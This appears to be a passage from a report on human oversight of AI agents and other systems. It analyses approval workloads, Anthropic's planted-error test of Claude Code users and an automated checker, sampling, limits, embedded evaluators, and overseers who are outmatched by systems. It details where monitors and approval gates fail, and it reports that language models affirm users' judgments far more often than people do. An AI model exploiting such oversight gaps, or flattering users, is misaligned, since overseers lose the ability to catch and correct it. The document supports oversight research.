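These principles would have addressed real failures. In Poland, for example, a court challenge to a profile would have given the unemployed a way to object that did not depend on the clerk. But the principles can conflict with good oversight. Frequent rotation would waste experience, which gave radiologists some protection against wrong suggestions, and a group may follow its most confident member. Laux developed the principles mainly for public institutions and does not claim they would make AI risk-free.

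Green's proposal helps an organisation decide whether to use a system, and Laux's helps it organise oversight once the system is in use. An organisation could follow both by having outsiders run a planted-error test before launch and at intervals afterwards, and by publishing the results. The AI Act doesn't require this, but the Commission could recommend it in the guidelines that the European Parliament and Council have requested on applying Articles 14 and 26.

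## People supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal through a long chain of actions, such as searching files, sending messages and paying invoices, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. People who supervise agents often have much less time than a recruiter who checks ranking software, and the agent does not wait for them. The recruiter can spend three minutes on an application, and no applicant gets an answer until the recruiter has decided.

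An agent can do more in an hour than its overseer can read. Many of its actions take effect at once, so an early mistake can distort everything that follows before anyone notices. The agent may also be better at the work than the overseer, who may then miss an error even after reading every line. Research on how fatigue and time pressure affect overseers is only beginning. RC Trust's *What happens to human oversight when AI Acts more and more Independently?* describes one such project, which started in November 2026.

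### How long the tasks have become

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long skilled people take to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on METR's newer and harder tasks. The horizon on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, doubles about every 3.6 months, and a year at that pace would multiply it by ten.

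The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Everyday work is also messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's and Google's own data to argue that METR-based estimates of the task length AI can handle at an 80% success rate are 33 times what OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times Google's figure.

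An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours fails at about half of the tasks of that length. Its overseer receives what looks like three days of finished work and has to find out whether the agent failed. This difficulty doesn't depend on the exact figure.

### The arithmetic of approval

The most familiar safeguard is to make the agent ask before it acts. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions an hour and asks for approval of 10% of them. The overseer gets 40 requests an hour, and the time for each is

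seconds per request = 3,600 × share of the hour available ÷ requests per hour

| Overseer's situation | Requests per hour | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no other work | 40 | 90 |
| One agent, other work takes 80% of the hour | 40 | 18 |
| Three agents, no other work | 120 | 30 |
| Three agents, other work takes 80% of the hour | 120 | 6 |

Ninety seconds is enough for many requests, but few people would accept a job that was only answering them. An overseer with other work to do has 18 seconds per request, enough to read about 70 words. If it takes ten seconds to remember what the agent was doing, eight are left for the decision.

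The agent also takes 360 actions an hour that nobody approves. Approval stops a harmful action only if the action triggers a request and the overseer catches it. If 80% of harmful actions trigger requests and the overseer catches half of those, 60% still go through. Requiring approval for more actions would cover more of the harmful ones, but the overseer would probably catch a smaller share of those.

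### What users do with the requests

The most detailed published data come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Its users could approve actions one by one or let it proceed without asking. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a study Anthropic published in February 2026 found that new users let it proceed for the whole session in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. The interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises the study.

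In Baum and Laux's terms, these users were changing from gates into switches. Watching for trouble instead of confirming routine steps may be a sensible use of their attention, but someone who no longer approves actions can stop only what they notice in time. The extra interruptions don't prove that experienced users were watching more carefully, because they may also set harder tasks.

When the agent does ask, people nearly always agree. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an approval rate of 93% from Anthropic's earlier data, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. As with the Polish clerks, such a rate could mean that people didn't check the requests or that the requests were fine. But when the agent presented a plan for the whole task, users rejected 39% of the plans, which makes the first explanation more likely for at least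 some of them. Users seem willing to disagree when they are given something worth judging, and a plan is easier to compare with what they wanted than a single command is.

Anthropic then planted errors, as the Polish ministry could have done. A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automated checker that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

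Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 40 requests an hour, an overseer would reach 50 in 75 minutes. However, the two rates come from different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

The test probably understates how careful people are with their own work, since the testers had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic sells the checker, and it published no figure from this test for how many safe commands the checker would have blocked. The developer Simon Willison finds it easy to believe that the checker beats constant approval, but he points out that it still missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026).

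The published counts suggest that a person would catch few of the dangerous commands the checker misses. The checker let 116 through, and the testers stopped six of them. They would have stopped about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the checker's. The numbers are small, but some commands may have been hard for both to recognise. Adding these testers to the checker would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89% to 89.6%.

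In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, which makes sense if such changes are rare enough to get careful attention.

### Four ways to oversee an agent

Having a person approve an agent's actions is only one way to supervise it. A housing association, for example, might use an agent to handle tenants' repair requests. The agent might take 3,200 actions a day as it reads messages, decides which repairs are urgent, and books and pays contractors.

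A manager could approve each action, or step in only when software raises an alert, for instance about an unusually large invoice. The association could also set limits beforehand, so that the agent cannot spend more than €500 or close a complaint that a tenant has marked as unresolved. Someone could also review a sample of finished cases every week. The table shows how well each method meets the four criteria.

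| Method | Accountability | Transparency | Autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | There is a name on every action, but that person may take the blame for a hopeless workload | The manager sees single steps and may miss where they lead | The manager may refuse, but the pace discourages it | A tenant's circumstances could get attention, if there were time |
| Stepping in on alerts | The manager shares it with whoever chose what triggers an alert | Good for flagged cases, poor for all others | There is time to think, though the alert suggests what to think about | Tenants whose problem triggers no alert get no human attention |
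| Setting limits beforehand | It falls on the people who set the limits, who have real power | Tenants and auditors can read the rules if the association publishes them | The association decides without time pressure, but tenants need someone who can make exceptions | Everyone gets the same rules, which may suit unusual cases badly |
| Reviewing samples afterwards | Strong if reviewers must report and can have the agent changed | Auditors can see whole cases | Reviewers can form their own view; tenants benefit only if someone reverses the error | Reviewers can compare groups of tenants |

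Limits are the only one of these kinds of oversight that works at any speed. Baum and Laux explain that the other kinds require judging whether a decision was acceptable, whereas limits require judging whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough. They think this may remain workable for agents when correcting single decisions no longer is. Willison similarly wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. But limits stop only what somebody foresaw, so an agent that stays under a €500 limit can still send the wrong contractor to every flat in a building.

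Samples can reveal problems nobody foresaw, provided that they are common. If a share *p* of actions is wrong and someone reviews *n* at random, the chance of seeing at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 100 reviews a day, the chance of catching at least one error is 63% if the error occurs in one action out of 100, but about 10% if it occurs in one out of 1,000, which at this volume still means three errors a day. Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch rare disasters such as an ignored gas leak, for which the association needs a limit or an alert. A reasonable combination would use limits for anything irreversible, alerts for doubtful cases and samples for the rest, and reserve approval for the few decisions a day that a manager can consider properly.

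### Three months of reviewing a learning assistant

Reviewing an AI's behaviour afterwards gives people time, but it can be dreary work. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors of a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and give feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The assistant was a chatbot rather than an agent, but it had 2,493 interactions in total, too many for anyone to have followed live.

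The tutors had enough freedom and a manageable workload. They disliked the repetition and, above all, not knowing whether their feedback changed anything. In week nine, the researchers made six changes to the software.

| Change | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations, for example by length | Among the most valued; made the work more interesting |
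| Peer sharing | Let tutors post an interaction for the others to discuss | Among the most valued; created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Welcome, but tutors wanted it more often |
| Save for later | Let tutors put a conversation aside | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to bring cases to colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to the anonymous student, who could not reply | A more direct way to intervene, but little sense of connection |
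| Change in the assistant | Revised its instructions using the tutors' feedback | Showed tutors some effect, but happened only once |

The tutors continued to doubt their influence, and they were largely right. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of their feedback before letting it change the assistant, so the feedback had an effect only in that one revision. The tutors lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, which a better screen could not give them.

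The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that someone responsible for the course has to decide how much help students should get, and that no interface can settle this. Otherwise, whichever tutor opens the conversation decides. Bankers in the European experiment faced the same problem when they asked whose idea of fairness they were supposed to apply.

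The study included only eight tutors, who used the new software for about three weeks, so it cannot show how large any improvement was. Almost all the tutors reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes, but most rated the task as equally or less sociable, perhaps because sharing cases made them notice what was missing. Everyone was also busier at the end of term, which may have affected their answers. The study examined how the work felt, not whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's errors.

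### When AI helps the overseer

The tutors proposed having software group similar conversations, and Faas and colleagues add that it could summarise each group. Anyone supervising an agent that takes 3,200 actions a day needs some help of this kind, but they may no longer judge independently once they have read a summary.

Baum and Laux distinguish two relationships between a person and a system. In one, the person and the system assess the same case separately, as when a radiologist examines a mammogram and an AI system marks it. In the other, the system is part of how the person thinks, as when a surgeon uses a display that projects images of structures beneath the skin onto the patient. The surgeon may do excellent work, but can't easily notice when the projection is wrong, because the surgeon relies on it to see those structures.

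A housing manager who reads only a summary of the agent's day is in the same position as the surgeon. If the summary leaves out an unanswered message about a gas leak, the manager won't know to act, despite having full authority to do so. Using a different model for the summary may help, but two models with similar training could miss the same things. The manager would stay more independent by reading a few randomly chosen cases in full each day and hearing complaints directly from tenants. The association could also test the arrangement by leaving a known problem out of some managers' summaries and counting how many of them still find it.

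AI assistance can still be useful. The checker in Anthropic's test caught over six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. But if the checker does nearly all the catching, calling the result human oversight is misleading. The people in charge should then answer for choosing the checker, testing it and deciding what it may let through.

### Humans around the loop

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on an individual overseer's relationship with the machine. Banks starts from research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that professional expertise develops through interaction with others and is not simply something an individual possesses. If so, an overseer's ability to judge depends on colleagues, the system's developers and the people its decisions affect.

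AI can weaken these relationships. A professional who has a confident answer from an AI has less reason to ask a colleague. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did this. Someone who gets used to such agreement may become less willing to hear criticism from colleagues, which an overseer needs most.

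The theory fits several of the earlier cases. Uber's fourth driver got an interview, which could bring out facts that the software did not have. The statistics tutors were already sharing anonymised conversations privately before anyone gave them a button for it. But Banks argues for the theory without testing it, and relationships can also do harm. Polish clerks had close ties to their managers, some of whom told them not to override the algorithm. The useful relationships are probably those in which people can disagree without being penalised, and that depends on how an institution protects them.

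### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In autumn 2026 two AI companies tried to build such a relationship with outsiders. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic reasoned that the public cannot see all the relevant evidence, some of which is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so outsiders should examine it and publish their conclusions. It added that evaluators need expertise and independence, so they cannot own shares in the company.

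METR's team at Anthropic has six people, with company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but the company can require redactions. In November OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

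The first results show both the value and the limits of this access. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator who only wanted to keep its access would have had a reason to leave out the second finding.

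METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. When a credit-scoring formula is secret, European law lets a regulator or court see it and decide what the affected person may know. A similar rule would suit these reports better than letting the company under review decide what to redact.

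Embedded evaluators mainly improve transparency. They add less to accountability, because their influence comes from publishing and a company can ignore a critical report. They also don't represent the people affected by a model's decisions, so they cover only part of what Banks has in mind.

### When the system is better than its overseer

People disagree about whether human oversight can remain meaningful once a system outperforms the people who supervise it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* is sceptical. Like Bainbridge, it argues that overseers lose skill when a system takes over their work, so the better the system gets, the less able they are to notice when it is wrong. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts score about 65% and the leading model about 94%. The article recommends requiring proof that overseers can override the system and giving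 them regular practice without AI.

The error threshold from the planted-error example strengthens the sceptical case. Recruiters who caught 60% of errors and spoiled 2% of correct recommendations were useful only if the system was wrong in more than about 3.2% of cases. If the work became so advanced that they caught only 20% of errors and spoiled 5% of correct recommendations, they would do more harm than good unless the system was wrong in more than 20% of cases. A system that outperforms its overseers is unlikely to be wrong that often.

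Practice without AI can slow the loss of skill, but it can't make a person as good as a system that already outperforms them. If oversight means redoing the work and comparing the answers, the sceptics are right that people can't oversee such a system.

Overseers often don't have to redo the work to check it. A housing manager who could not plan a thousand repairs can still phone a tenant and ask whether the heating works. Someone who can't write payroll software can check whether it pays 50 employees correctly. The test in the World Economic Forum article, whether the overseer could still do the job without AI, is too strict where people can check the result separately.

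Current systems are also weaker at some kinds of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses are a reason to keep people involved now, but they may not last. A more durable reason is that some decisions require authority as well as skill. A person has to decide whether elderly tenants get their repairs first, and answer to the tenants for that decision, even if an AI system could argue the case better.

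The right answer seems to depend on whether people can check the result without relying on the system or matching its expertise. A manager can easily confirm that the heating works, but would need an engineer at least as good as the agent to check its judgement that a cracked wall is safe. Refusing to use the agent could also lead to deaths if it is more reliable than the engineers. The association could test the agent by having it assess walls from the original photographs in old surveys, then comparing its answers with what builders found when they opened up the walls.
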